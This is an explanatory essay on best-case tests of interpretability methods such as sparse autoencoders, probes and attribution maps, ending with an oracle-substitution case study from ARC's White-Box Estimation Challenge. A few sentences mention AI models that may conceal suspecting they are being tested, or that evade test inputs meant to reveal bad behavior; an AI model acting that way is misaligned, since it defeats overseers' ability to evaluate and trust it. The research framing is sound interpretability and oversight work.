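# Best-case tests of interpretability methods: when they rule a method out and when a pass proves little

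## What a best-case test is, and the four methods it is used on

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks represent internally and how they arrive at their outputs. A network processes each input in layers, and each layer produces a vector of numbers called its activation. Many interpretability methods are meant to turn these vectors into something a person can read. These methods are hard to check because nobody knows beforehand what a trained network contains. A best-case test runs a method under conditions at least as favorable as those of its intended use, to see whether it does what its users claim.

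Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built such a test for sparse autoencoders, small networks that split each activation into a few parts, each meant to represent one feature, or property of the input. They drew 16,384 random directions in a 768-dimensional space, one for each feature. To make each artificial activation, they picked some of the directions (about 34 on average), scaled each one and added them up. They trained autoencoders only on these sums, then compared the learned directions with the original ones.

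The paper calls this design both a "controlled lower-bound test" and a "best-case scenario". The lower bound is on difficulty, since activations in a real language model are presumably at least as hard to decompose. An architecture that fails this test is therefore unlikely to work on a real model, so a failure tends to be stronger evidence than a pass. None of the architectures trained in the paper recovered the directions perfectly.

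Some best-case tests are easier than others. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made some features occur together and arranged others in hierarchies, as they expect of real features, and they gave the autoencoders fewer parts than there were features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) set an easier test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They used 3,200 independent directions, gave the autoencoder exactly 3,200 parts, and chose a setting that matched the true average of 20 active features at a time.

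### Claims, ceilings, floors and oracles

The claim under test is the exact statement that the result should support or refute. *SynthSAEBench* tests the claim that an autoencoder trained to rebuild activations from a few parts learns the directions used to create them. This is much narrower than "sparse autoencoders work". An autoencoder can rebuild activations accurately from the wrong directions, in which case it passes a test of reconstruction but fails a test of recovery.

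A recovery score, for example 0.7, is hard to interpret without knowing which scores were possible. The ceiling is the best score that a method, or any method of its kind, can reach once the tester has removed a stated difficulty. The floor is the score of a control that cannot have the property being tested. A tester can measure the score for perfect performance with an oracle, a stand-in that receives the true answer. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, added an oracle and controls to the synthetic benchmark. The oracle uses 4,096 of the true directions as its dictionary and returns their exact strengths. The controls include an autoencoder with random weights and one whose learned directions Chanin shuffled, so that they no longer belong to the parts that use them.

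The supervised reference, a solution trained with correct labels on the same activations, falls between the floor and the oracle. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used a simple classifier for each feature as this reference. Such a classifier still has to learn from examples and can make mistakes, but when it succeeds, the information was available to the autoencoder in the activations.

### Why researchers build favorable cases

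The "true features" of a trained language model are unknown, as Chanin points out, so researchers cannot check a method's output against them and instead judge autoencoders by indirect scores. More data would not solve this problem, because the field has no satisfying formal definition of a feature, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025).

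Explanations of a model's behavior have the same problem. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, observe that interpretability tools are needed most where no other method can check the answer. One of their examples is Anthropic's use of such tools to look for signs that its Claude models suspected they were being tested but didn't say so. Human researchers' explanations could serve as an answer key, but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) warns that these can be subjective or incomplete, and that an AI agent being evaluated may have memorized the published analysis.

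The usual solution is to build a known answer into the data or the model. An experimenter can make the data from scratch, as in *SynthSAEBench*, or keep the structure of real data and add a known effect to it. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) uses this second approach on language models' answers, under the name "plasmode". An experimenter can also train a model to follow a known rule, such as a decision tree in *Pando* (2026).

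Karvonen and colleagues studied odd behaviors that had arisen naturally, rather than behaviors they had planted. They edited the prompts and measured how often each behavior still occurred, which gave them known answers to check a tool's predictions against. Predicting these outcomes has no direct use, since anyone with access to the model could make the edits and measure the results. The researchers defend the test as a proxy, arguing that a tool that fails when the answer is available is unlikely to work when it isn't.

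### Linear features and superposition

Tests with planted directions grant the method an assumption about how networks store information. The linear representation hypothesis holds that concepts correspond to directions in activation space. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write it as

h(x) ≈ ρ₁(x)w₁ + ρ₂(x)w₂ + … + ρₙ(x)wₙ

where h(x) is the activation for the input x, each w is a fixed direction, and each ρ(x) gives the value of a property such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". A French sentence about a dog then has an activation that contains both directions, added together.

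There is good evidence that models represent some concepts as single directions, but Sharkey and colleagues report that at least some models don't represent all concepts this way. Researchers have also begun to study concepts that form curved shapes. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) uses planted circles, spheres and spirals in place of single directions. A test in which every feature is a single direction therefore makes the autoencoder's task easier.

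In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of 768 dimensions holds at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, so the 16,384 feature directions in *SynthSAEBench*, about 21 per dimension, have to overlap. A readout along one direction then also picks up some of the others, which is called interference. Superposition is a leading explanation for neurons that respond to several unrelated things, and such neurons are the reason researchers look for directions instead of reading neurons one by one.

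Interference does little harm as long as few features are active at once. In an example from Shi and colleagues, two features that are each either 0 or 1 share a single number, h = f₁ − f₂, which is 1 if only the first is on and −1 if only the second is on. The positive part of h serves as the estimate of f₁, and the positive part of −h as the estimate of f₂. These estimates are wrong only when both features are on, because the features then cancel and h is 0. If each feature is on 1% of the time, independently of the other, the estimates account for about 99% of each feature's variance. The best linear estimate accounts for half of it, however rare the features are.

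### Logistic probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from the network's activations. A logistic probe computes the probability

p = σ(w·h + b), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

where h is the activation. Training adjusts the weights w and the bias b on labeled examples until p is high for inputs that have the property and low for the others. Suppose that a probe for French has w = (1.5, −1) and b = −0.5. For the activation (2, 1) the expression in the brackets comes to 1.5, and p is about 0.82.

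The researcher has to choose the property in advance and supply the labels, so a probe cannot find a concept that nobody thought of. Sharkey and colleagues stress that probes detect correlations. A successful probe shows that the information is in the activation, but the network may not use it.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. Its encoder turns an activation x into a long list z of numbers, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from the list:

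z = ReLU(Ex + e)

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, the matrix E and the vectors e and b are learned, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Each entry of z is a latent, with its own direction d, and the directions together make up the dictionary. In the simplest version, training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

on average over many activations. The squared distance rewards accurate reconstruction. The second term is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its weight. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest latents.

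This loss has no term for the true features. Korznikov and colleagues describe the assumption that accurate reconstruction from few latents will lead to them anyway as a fundamental premise of the method. This premise can fail. Suppose the activation (3, 4) is the sum of two true features, one along each axis. Two latents along the axes reconstruct it exactly with strengths 3 and 4, at a penalty of 7λ. A single latent along (0.6, 0.8) also reconstructs it exactly, with strength 5 and a penalty of 5λ. If the two features usually occur together in these proportions, the loss favors the merged latent over the two correct ones.

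### Neuron labels

A neuron label is a short text that says what a neuron or latent responds to, for example "names of months". Usually a language model writes it after reading passages on which the unit fired strongly. To score the label, a second model reads it along with new passages and predicts on which of them the unit fires. The simplest score is the share of correct predictions,

S = (1/n) Σ 1[ŷᵢ = yᵢ]

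where yᵢ is 1 if the unit fired on passage i and 0 if it did not, ŷᵢ is the prediction, and the bracket counts 1 when the two agree. With ten passages, of which the model gets eight right, S is 0.8. Other versions ask for the strength of the activation as well.

The score depends heavily on which passages the test uses. If the unit fires on one passage in a thousand and the test uses ordinary text, a worthless label that makes the model answer "no" every time scores 0.999. Even with a fair choice of passages, the score shows only how well the label predicts when the unit fires. Shi and colleagues note that a network may not use a feature even if words describe it well. *SynthSAEBench* can't be used to test labels because its artificial activations come with no text to describe, so a best-case test of labels needs another kind of planted truth.

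### Gradient attribution maps

An attribution map gives each part of an input, such as a pixel or a word, a score for how much it mattered to the output. Gradient methods take the score from the derivative of the output y. One common form multiplies the derivative by the value of the part:

Aᵢ = xᵢ · ∂y/∂xᵢ

For y = 3x₁ − x₂ and the input (1, 2), the scores are 3 and −2, which add up to the output, 1. Here the map is exactly right. But a derivative describes very small changes, and Sharkey and colleagues caution that the approximation is sometimes poor. Suppose y is x₁ + x₂, capped at 1, and both inputs are 1. A small change to either input leaves y at 1, so both scores are zero, even though setting both inputs to 0 would reduce y to 0.

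*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) separates truth about the data from truth about the model in defining a correct map. Some image classifiers recognize fish partly by the fingers of the people holding them. A map that highlights the fingers is right about the model, even though fingers have nothing to do with being a fish. The framework uses truth about the model and defines the correct answer as one number per input feature, that feature's actual contribution to the prediction.

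### Ceilings on the method and ceilings on the score

A poor result can come from a limit on what the method can find or from a limit in the score. The autoencoders that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend for their benchmark have 4,096 latents, so with one feature per latent they can represent at most a quarter of the 16,384 directions, however well they train. A method's limit can also depend on its fine details. For the two features that share one number, a linear estimate of a feature's value explains at most half the variance, while a logistic probe does nearly as well as any method can, because it only has to put a threshold between 0 and 1. Other limits apply to every method. Shi and colleagues place three features in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. When all three are equally active, they cancel to zero, and no readout can distinguish this from all three being off.

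The score also has limits. One of the two main recovery scores in *SynthSAEBench* pairs latents with true directions and averages how well each pair aligns. Since it counts only as many pairs as there are latents, the oracle with 4,096 correct directions gets a perfect 1.0 while lacking three quarters of the features. Other scores have worse defects. Chanin examined one that measures whether a classifier can detect a planted feature from a few latents. Almost every trained autoencoder scored above 0.99, although their alignment with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so the score barely distinguishes better autoencoders from worse ones. On another score, which measures how well an unwanted correlation can be removed, the oracle ranked below 11 of 35 trained autoencoders.

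Neuroscientists have long faced a version of this problem. Brain recordings are noisy, so even a perfect model of the brain would not match them exactly. Neuroscientists call the best attainable match the noise ceiling. *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* (2024) explains that if the best model reaches a low ceiling, the remedy may be a more sensitive experiment. The ceiling also has to be estimated, and Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) found in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* that existing estimators give values that are too low in various settings. This can make a model seem as good as possible when it could still improve.

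Sometimes nobody can compute the best score any predictor could reach. Karvonen and colleagues let an AI agent use interpretability tools to predict whether a prompt edit would change a model's behavior, and some of those outcomes may be unpredictable without running the model on the edited prompt. They therefore compared the agent's performance with each tool to that of a baseline agent that saw only the transcript. None of the three tools they tried improved on the baseline. It is hard to tell how much of this result is due to the tools without knowing how much better any predictor could have done.

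## Why a failure usually tells you more than a pass

If a method does what its users claim in real use, it should also do so under easier conditions, so failing a best-case test casts doubt on the claim. Medical researchers use the same reasoning when they plan trials. In an early trial of CRISP, a tool that assesses patients' risk of bowel cancer to guide decisions about screening, trained researchers delivered the tool. *The use of a risk assessment and decision support tool (CRISP)* (2018) argues that if the tool could not change screening when applied in this ideal way, it would have no chance in the real world.

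A method that succeeds under easy conditions may still fail under hard ones. In medicine, an efficacy trial tests whether a treatment can work, and an effectiveness trial tests whether it works in practice, as *Tempering implementation optimism* (2025) explains. Heather (2014), in *The efficacy-effectiveness distinction in trials of alcohol brief intervention*, notes that efficacy is necessary for effectiveness but not sufficient. A pass therefore mostly justifies a harder trial. The next step can also depend on the size of the effect. The CRISP team planned a larger trial in ordinary practice if the benefit was moderate, but would go straight to planning wide use if it was large.

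Heather also points out that if a treatment fails in ordinary practice and nobody has run an efficacy trial first, we can't tell whether the treatment doesn't work or never properly reached the patients. Interpretability has the same problem. If a sparse autoencoder trained on a real language model has no latent for deception, the autoencoder may have missed the feature, or the model may not have one. A best-case test helps to separate these explanations because the feature is certainly there.

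### What the argument takes for granted

A failure counts against a claim about a method only if the test is easier than real use, success was possible, the researchers ran the method competently, and the score measures what was claimed.

Artificial conditions can remove things that help a method as well as things that make its task harder. According to *The Concept of Clinical Economics and its Relation with Effectiveness* (2017), a treatment sometimes works better in practice than in the ideal trial, partly because doctors and patients can choose it to suit the individual. Similarly, a language model that labels neurons might rely on the regularities of ordinary text and do worse on artificial strings, even if the strings look simpler to the experimenter.

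A test can also be impossible to pass for reasons unrelated to the claim, as when an autoencoder has fewer latents than there are features to find.

It is hard to judge from a result alone whether a method was applied competently. *Theory-Driven Process Evaluation of the SHINE Trial* (2015) distinguishes "theory failure", when a treatment doesn't address the cause of the problem, from "implementation failure", when it isn't delivered as designed. Heather gives the example of a Dutch program that encouraged family doctors to counsel heavy drinkers. The program had no effect, apparently because it persuaded too few doctors to offer the counseling, so the result doesn't show whether the counseling works. Training an autoencoder on too few activations, or with a badly chosen sparsity penalty, would be a comparable implementation failure.

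Some trained autoencoders outranked the oracle on one score that Chanin examined. A low result on a score like that is weak evidence that an autoencoder learned the wrong directions.

### Putting numbers on a pass and a failure

Bayes' rule gives the strength of each result. In the form that Titelbaum (2024) uses, it needs a prior, which is the probability of the claim before the test, and two likelihoods, which are the probabilities of the result if the claim is true and if it is false. Let p be the prior, a the chance that a true claim passes, and b the chance that a false claim passes. Then

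P(true | pass) = ap / (ap + b(1 − p))

P(true | failure) = (1 − a)p / ((1 − a)p + (1 − b)(1 − p))

Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 0.5, and the test is easy: a true claim passes 95% of the time and a false one 70%. A failure lowers the claim's probability to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.30), or about 0.14. A pass raises it only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.70), or about 0.58.

A failure tells you more because a pass was likely anyway. Averaged over both possibilities, this test produces a pass 82.5% of the time. The beliefs after a pass and after a failure, weighted by how often each occurs, must average to the original 0.5, so a failure, which is rarer, must move belief much further than a pass does.

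Controls make a pass more informative. For example, random dictionaries sometimes do well on tests meant for trained autoencoders, so a researcher can require a method to beat them clearly to pass. The table shows what happens if controls cut the false claim's pass rate to 10%, and if faults in the test then make a true claim fail 40% of the time.

| Test | True claim passes | False claim passes | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
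|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, without controls | 95% | 70% | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| Easy, with controls | 95% | 10% | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| With controls, but faulty | 60% | 10% | 0.86 | 0.31 |

A pass multiplies the odds that the claim is true by a/b, and a failure divides them by (1 − b)/(1 − a). If true claims pass more often than false ones, a failure changes the odds more than a pass does exactly when a + b is greater than 1. Easy tests meet this condition because nearly every claim passes them. The easy test with controls barely meets it. A pass on that test multiplies the odds by 9.5, and a failure divides them by 18.

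These numbers are only as accurate as the estimates behind them. People who start with different priors will also end with different probabilities. On the easy test without controls, a supporter who starts at 0.9 still believes the claim at 0.60 after a failure. The pass rate of a false claim is especially hard to estimate because "the claim is false", which Titelbaum calls the catchall, covers many hypotheses. An autoencoder might merge features that occur together, split one feature among several latents, or learn directions that match nothing. Each of these faults has its own chance of passing the test, and the 70% is an average over all of them.

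### When the test is at fault

A claim leads to a prediction only when combined with assumptions about the data, the equipment and the score. If the prediction fails, the claim or at least one of the assumptions is false, but the failure alone doesn't show which. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem, after Pierre Duhem, who described it for experiments in physics, and W. V. O. Quine, who extended it to knowledge in general.

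The problem can be serious even if each premise looks safe. Suppose researchers are 89% sure of each of the four premises above, the premises are independent, and a true claim always fails if any of them is false. The chance that all four hold is 0.89⁴, or about 63%. A true claim then passes only about 60% of the time, which gives the last row of the table. A failure leaves belief in the claim at about 0.31, whereas a sound test would have lowered it to 0.05. The failure is also evidence against the test, because it raises the chance that a premise was false from 37% to about 54%.

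On this faulty test, a pass is stronger evidence than a failure. A pass still raises belief in the claim to 0.86, because the faults only make true claims less likely to pass.

Researchers can recover much of a failure's lost strength as evidence by checking the test's premises separately, for example by confirming that an oracle gets the top score. They can also build a second test differently. If its faults are independent of the first test's, another failure lowers belief in the method from 0.31 to about 0.16.

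### Hoop tests and most-likely cases

Political scientists often have only a few wars or revolutions to study, so they have thought carefully about how much they can learn from a single case. In 1975 Harry Eckstein proposed looking for most-likely cases, in which a theory should hold if it holds anywhere. Levy (2008), in *Case Studies*, calls this reasoning an inverse "Sinatra inference", after the song "New York, New York", because a theory that can't make it there can't make it anywhere. A failure in such a case greatly lowers confidence in the theory, while a success raises it only modestly.

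Levy's example is Graham Allison's 1971 study of the Cuban missile crisis. One theory of foreign policy treats a government as a single rational decision-maker, and a nuclear crisis should suit that theory well. But the evidence contradicted many of its predictions. The evidence fit better with two other theories, one about organizational routines and one about bargaining among officials, even though both were unlikely to do well in a crisis. The same pattern would have been unsurprising in a budget dispute.

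In *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science*, Van Evera (1997) grades tests by how certain and how unique their predictions are. A prediction is certain if it must come true when the theory is right, and unique if no other known theory makes it. In the terms used above, *a* is high for a certain prediction and *b* is low for a unique one.

A prediction that is certain but not unique provides a hoop test, which a theory must pass to remain viable. Van Evera's example is whether a murder suspect was in the state on the day of the murder. If not, the suspect is innocent. If so, that is only weak evidence of guilt, because many other people were in the state too. A best-case test without good controls is roughly a hoop test.

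Good controls bring a best-case test closer to what Van Evera calls a "doubly decisive" test, like a security film that shows the bank robbers' faces. However, Mahoney observes that enough doubt about a hoop test turns it into a "straw in the wind", which provides some evidence but is not decisive.

People can agree on the evidence and still disagree about how certain the prediction was. Some historians hold that American leaders conspired to start the Spanish-American War of 1898 in order to seize the Philippines. Critics reply that the leaders' diaries and letters mention no such plot. Defenders answer that good conspirators leave no records, so the missing evidence counts only weakly against the theory. Levy recommends that researchers specify in advance what evidence would make them accept or reject a theory. For an interpretability method, this means getting its supporters to agree before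 the test that the method should pass.

### What makes a pass count

In *Severe Testing*, the philosopher Deborah Mayo (2025) sets two requirements for a pass to be good evidence. The data must agree with the claim, and there must be a high probability that the claim would not have passed so well if it were false. A test that meets the second requirement is severe. In the example above, the easy test would catch a false claim only 30% of the time without controls, but 90% of the time with them.

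Mayo's earlier book, *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), describes a pass that proved almost nothing, the kind of result Mayo calls "bad evidence, no test". From 2007 to 2010, more than 100 cancer patients joined trials at Duke University that relied on a statistical model to predict how they would respond to chemotherapy. The model had done well in cross-validation, a check on data kept out of its training. But a student warned that the developers had removed over half the samples and kept those that fitted the model best. When researchers at another center kept the training and test data properly separate, the predictions were no better than chance.

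Milder forms of selection also weaken a pass. Suppose a team trains five autoencoders with different settings and reports only the best one. If the claim is false and each autoencoder has an independent 10% chance of passing, at least one will pass 41% of the time. A pass then raises belief in the claim from 0.5 to about 0.71, compared with 0.90 for a single attempt.

This calculation works because its pass rates describe the whole procedure, including the attempts the team didn't report. Mayo criticizes the Bayes factor test, a common Bayesian method, for leaving those attempts out. The test compares how probable the observed data are under two hypotheses, and the result is the same however many hypotheses or settings the researchers tried first.

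Beating a weak rival is not a severe test either. In an example Mayo discusses, someone sees one white swan and compares two hypotheses: that 90% of swans are white, and that all swans are black. This observation rules out the second hypothesis but barely tests the first, since the true share could be 30% or 60%. Likewise, beating random directions rules out one way an autoencoder could be wrong, but the autoencoder might still merge every pair of features that usually occur together.

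Mayo uses severity to measure how well a claim has been tested, not how probable it is. Physicists thought the Higgs particle probably existed long before they had tested the claim well, around 2012. The difference matters less for failures, because under both approaches the strength of the evidence depends largely on how likely a true claim was to pass. If a working method would very probably have passed, a failure is good evidence that the method doesn't work.

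### When a pass is the stronger result

The asymmetry reverses when the test is deliberately hard. In what Eckstein calls a least-likely case, a theory has little chance of succeeding. Levy notes that success in such a case greatly raises confidence in the theory, while failure lowers it only modestly. For example, if a true claim passes 30% of the time and a false one 2%, a pass raises the probability that the claim is true from 0.5 to about 0.94, while a failure lowers it only to about 0.42.

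Of the two synthetic tests of sparse autoencoders described earlier, the one by Korznikov and colleagues is easier, so a failure on it is more damaging. A success is more impressive on the harder test, *SynthSAEBench*.

How much a pass or a failure tells you also depends on how the claim is worded. Suppose an experimenter trains a model to keep a random ten-letter string secret, and an interpretability tool then recovers the string. If nobody leaked it, this one pass shows that the tool can extract hidden information, because a lucky guess is practically impossible. Van Evera calls this a smoking-gun test. A failure would show much less, because the tool might still find other secrets.

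Hard tests can be unfair to a method. Van Evera warns that a valid theory may fail when other forces mask its effect or the conditions it requires are absent. Sparse autoencoders, for instance, assume that only a few features are active at a time. If an experimenter activates thousands of features at once and the autoencoder fails to recover them, the result helps show where the method stops working, but it is little evidence against the claim that the method works on sparse features.

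## Designing the test: what to idealize and what to measure

A researcher designing a best-case test decides which difficulties to remove and which score to record. Both decisions should come before the first run, because after a failure it is easy to find a reason to discount the result. The steps, in order, are to write down the claim, name the difficulty to remove, choose a design that removes it, add an oracle and a floor, set the score that will count as failure, and run the test.

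### From the claim to the run

The claim being tested should name the method, the data, what the method is supposed to find and how well it should do. "Our probe detects lies" is too vague to disprove. A more specific claim would be that a logistic probe, trained on 2,000 labeled answers from one model, correctly distinguishes lies from honest mistakes in new answers at least 90% of the time.

Interpretability methods are usually applied where nobody knows the right answer, labels are scarce, features overlap, and the language model that writes the explanations makes mistakes. A researcher who wants to rule a method out should remove as many of these difficulties as possible, so that few other explanations remain if the method fails.

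Removing difficulties one at a time is a better way to find out what holds a method back. *What Breaks in Multi-Image Schema Application* (2026) did this for a task in which AI models apply a schema across several images. Giving three models verified information about the individual images, in the right order, raised their accuracy by an average of 54.6 percentage points. A different repair did 60.6 points worse, so missing information about the images was the main bottleneck. The gain from supplying it was 36 points for GPT-4.1 and 75 for the smaller GPT-4.1-mini.

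The oracle should run before the method does. If it barely beats the existing method, the test can't detect any improvement. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026), a paper on datasets that automatic detectors assemble, describes an experiment on a module for correcting the timing of events. When the researchers gave the same forecasting method the true times, its error changed by only 0.024, about as much as it varied between random seeds, so no timing correction could have shown a clear benefit. They retracted the experiment and made this check a step to complete before registering a study.

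The failure threshold should lie between the control's score and the oracle's. Suppose the method's claimed accuracy is 90%, the oracle scores 96% and the control scores 50%. The researcher might call anything below 75% a failure, anything from 90% up a pass, and anything in between inconclusive. A working method should almost never score below the failure threshold, even with an unlucky seed, so the researcher needs to know how much scores vary between seeds before setting it.

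### Three designs

A failure on a real model leaves room for several excuses. The three common designs each remove a different one.

| Design | What the researcher grants | Excuse it removes | Excuse it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted ground truth | A known feature or rule, built into the data or the model | "The model may not contain it" | "Real models are different" |
| Supervised reference | Correct labels, for a comparison solution | "The information isn't in these activations" | "Nobody could find it without labels" |
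| Oracle substitution | The true value of one part of the procedure | "That part only needs improving" | "The other parts relied on the old value" |

Planting, as in *SynthSAEBench* and *Pando*, gives the most certain answer key, but the experimenter has to guess what real features are like.

A supervised reference avoids the guess because it uses a real model's activations. For example, a researcher can use labels to build a dictionary of directions and compare it with one that a sparse autoencoder learned without labels. If both dictionaries fail, either the information is missing or the reference is too weak.

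Oracle substitution replaces one part of a procedure with its true value and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, in a test of neuron labels, the model that predicts when a planted neuron fires can receive the neuron's true rule instead of the written label. If the model's predictions don't improve, more accurate labels won't help.

A small gain from an oracle doesn't show what else caused the failure. *BehaviorBench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting people's real decisions from records of their behavior, uses oracles to separate two kinds of failure. A large gain means the ordinary inputs didn't present useful information in the right form. If even the oracle does poorly, the decisions may depend on something the records don't contain, the labels may be ambiguous, or the cases may be hard.

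### A worked example of oracle substitution

A contest in 2026 produced an unusually detailed record of oracle substitution. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) set up the White-Box Estimation Challenge with AIcrowd, a competition platform. Contestants write a program that takes the weights of a random network and estimates its average output over random inputs, within a fixed computing budget. The obvious approach is to run the network on many inputs and average the outputs. ARC hopes for methods that work from the weights instead, because a highly intelligent AI system might not fall for test inputs designed to reveal bad behavior.

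Substitution works the same way in any procedure with several parts, so the contest can illustrate it even though it isn't about probes or autoencoders. *Measuring the Ceiling of a Method Class* (trim_qewas, August 2026) describes using substitution on an entry to Phase 1, in which the networks had 32 layers of 256 neurons. This is one participant's own report, and the entry ranked only 66th.

The entry has an analytic part that works through the network layer by layer, keeping track of the means and covariances of the neurons. It treats the inputs to each layer's neurons as jointly Gaussian. If a neuron's input has mean μ and standard deviation s, its average output after the ReLU is then

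s · (φ(t) + tΦ(t)), with t = μ/s

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution. For μ = 0 and s = 1, the average is about 0.40. The formula is exact in the first layer, but later inputs aren't quite Gaussian, so errors build up. The entry blends this analytic estimate with an ordinary average over sampled inputs.

Trying to improve the means and covariances could have taken months. Instead, trim_qewas replaced them with their true values at every layer, recalibrated a few constants and measured the result on 48 networks. The typical error of the analytic part fell from 0.507% to 0.091%, which makes its squared error about 31 times smaller. The contest score, where lower is better, fell from 18.6 to 5.5 (in units of 10⁻⁸), a factor of 3.36. Even with the true values, this score was 7.7 times worse than the second-placed entry's 0.72.

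No refinement of the means and covariances could close that gap, so trim_qewas did not build any. Measurements like this took about fifteen minutes each, and trim_qewas used them to rule out 54 families of methods.

The score improved much less than the analytic part because of the blending. If two estimates are independent and unbiased, with squared errors V and A, the best weighted average of them has a squared error of

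VA / (V + A)

In units of 10⁻⁶, the sampling part had V = 1.92 and the analytic part A = 23.4. The formula gives a blended error of 1.78, close to the measured 1.81. Dividing A by 31 reduces the blended error to about 0.54, a 3.3-fold improvement. Smaller gains in the analytic part have much less effect on the score. Halving its typical error improves the score by only 23%. *The Compendium* (2026), trim_qewas's companion volume, reports that this weak effect on the score led the contestant to discard ideas for many sessions. A part's own error is therefore worth measuring, as well as its effect on the final score.

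A result from a second contestant, Pepper, supports the ceiling. *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* (Pepper, 2026) describes a different method that also carries means and second moments from layer to layer. Pepper reports in the forum post *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE* that, with true means and covariances at every layer, the method's squared error was 0.81 in the same units, compared with about 0.76 for trim_qewas's analytic part.

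The comparison with second place was out of date within a day. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) reported on August 18 that the organizers had recomputed the leaderboard and removed the top two entries. The new leader scored 1.85 × 10⁻⁸. Exact means and covariances would still have left trim_qewas about a factor of three behind first place, so the verdict still holds, but by a smaller margin.

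The Phase 1 ceiling also applies only to networks of that shape. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) announced networks with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, a change meant to make methods of this type more competitive. In trim_qewas's measurements, the analytic error was roughly inversely proportional to network width, so the Phase 1 ceiling can't rule these methods out in Phase 2.

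### How the true value can make things worse

In another run, trim_qewas inserted only the true variances, which form the diagonal of the covariance matrix, and left the estimated covariances between neurons in place. The squared error of the analytic part became 8.5 times worse. (The contest score hardly showed it, because sampling carried most of the weight in the blend.)

This happens because the parts' errors were cancelling each other out. Suppose a procedure adds two quantities whose true values are both 5. It estimates them as 6 and 4 and gets the correct total, 10. Replacing the 6 with the true value corrects that estimate but makes the total 9, which is wrong.

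Other evidence from the contest fits this explanation. trim_qewas trained a model to predict the error in the standard deviations at each layer, and it accounted for 84% of the error's variance on new networks, but using the predictions to correct the error didn't help at any correction strength. jamesrahenry counted three contestants, including jamesrahenry, who independently found that errors cancel in tuned methods of this kind.

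Cancellation also weakens trim_qewas's claim that substitution gives an upper bound for every idea that acts through the replaced quantity. In the example with 6 and 4, the wrong value gives a better total than the true one. Similarly, multiplying the covariances in trim_qewas's entry by 0.9985 slightly improved the score, even though the true covariances in the last layer were about 25% larger than the estimates. Substitution shows the most a method can gain by making a quantity more accurate, but a method can exceed that limit by using a wrong value that improves the result.

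The usual remedy is to refit the other parts after each substitution, so that they stop compensating for an error the substitution removed. Refitting can also shrink an apparent gain. One learned correction seemed to improve the analytic part by 3.1%, but the gain fell to between 1.1% and 2.4% once the remaining constants were refitted along with it. Refitting needs data that the final score doesn't use. With only 50 networks, fitting even a single constant produced measurable overfitting.

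Refitting a few constants isn't always enough. The run with the true variances included this refitting and still came out 8.5 times worse, probably because no single constant could reconcile true variances with estimated covariances. Replacing both together improved the squared error by a factor of 1.10. Quantities that depend closely on each other should therefore be replaced together.

### Checking the substitution itself

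An oracle test needs a known result at both ends of its scale. It should reproduce the method's ordinary score when nothing is replaced, and give an answer the researcher can work out beforehand when everything is replaced. One of trim_qewas's tests applied an exact formula to exact inputs, which must give zero error. The error was 1.89%, which exposed a programming mistake that would have made the verdict on a whole class of methods unreliable.

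The main result, on exact means and covariances, lacks the check at the upper end, as trim_qewas acknowledges. The only substitute is a prediction, made in advance, that the error would be between 0.10% and 0.20%. The write-up counts the measured error of 0.091% as confirmation, although it is just below that range. Pepper's independent figure is better support.

Even a perfect estimator may not get a perfect score, because the reference answers can contain sampling error. AIcrowd calculates the contest's reference answers by averaging over a billion inputs, and according to its *ground truth* page, a perfect estimator would still have a squared error of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. With the software's default of 2.56 million inputs for local tests, that error is about 7 × 10⁻⁸, hundreds of times larger.

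Measuring the ceiling of each part separately and multiplying the results works only if the parts are independent. Inserting only the true covariances between neurons reduced the squared error by a factor of 1.15, and inserting only the true variances increased it by a factor of 8.5. If these effects multiplied, inserting both would make the error about seven times as large, but it made the error slightly smaller.

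Multiplying the separate improvement factors can also overestimate the combined gain. Two ways of improving the sampled inputs reduced the squared error by factors of 1.13 and 2.06 when used alone, which multiply to 2.33. Together they reduced it by a factor of only 1.53, because one partly undid the other. At first trim_qewas drew a general rule about new sampling schemes from this result, but then withdrew it because the experiment had tested only one combination.

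Results for the oracle and the real method belong in the same table. The entry could use its analytic estimate at an intermediate layer to correct the sampling error there, then carry the correction forward to the output. The table shows how much this reduced the final error when the correction used the exact mean at that layer (the oracle) and when it used the entry's own estimate.

| Layer of the correction | With the exact mean | With the entry's estimate |
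|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.24× | 1.25× |
| 4 | 2.05× | 1.16× |
| 16 | 5.11× | 1.10× |
| 30 | 76.3× | 1.10× |

The middle and right-hand columns together show that correcting deeper layers would be valuable if the estimates there were accurate enough. A reader who saw only the right-hand column might conclude that these corrections are pointless, while the middle column alone would lead them to expect a huge gain that the entry had no way to deliver.

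A baseline helps distinguish real gains from accidental ones. trim_qe applied corrections calculated from a different network, which shouldn't help. About half of the gains that had passed the earlier checks failed this control. The control is limited, however, because a correction that helps only by making all the outputs slightly larger or smaller can help just as much when it comes from the wrong network.

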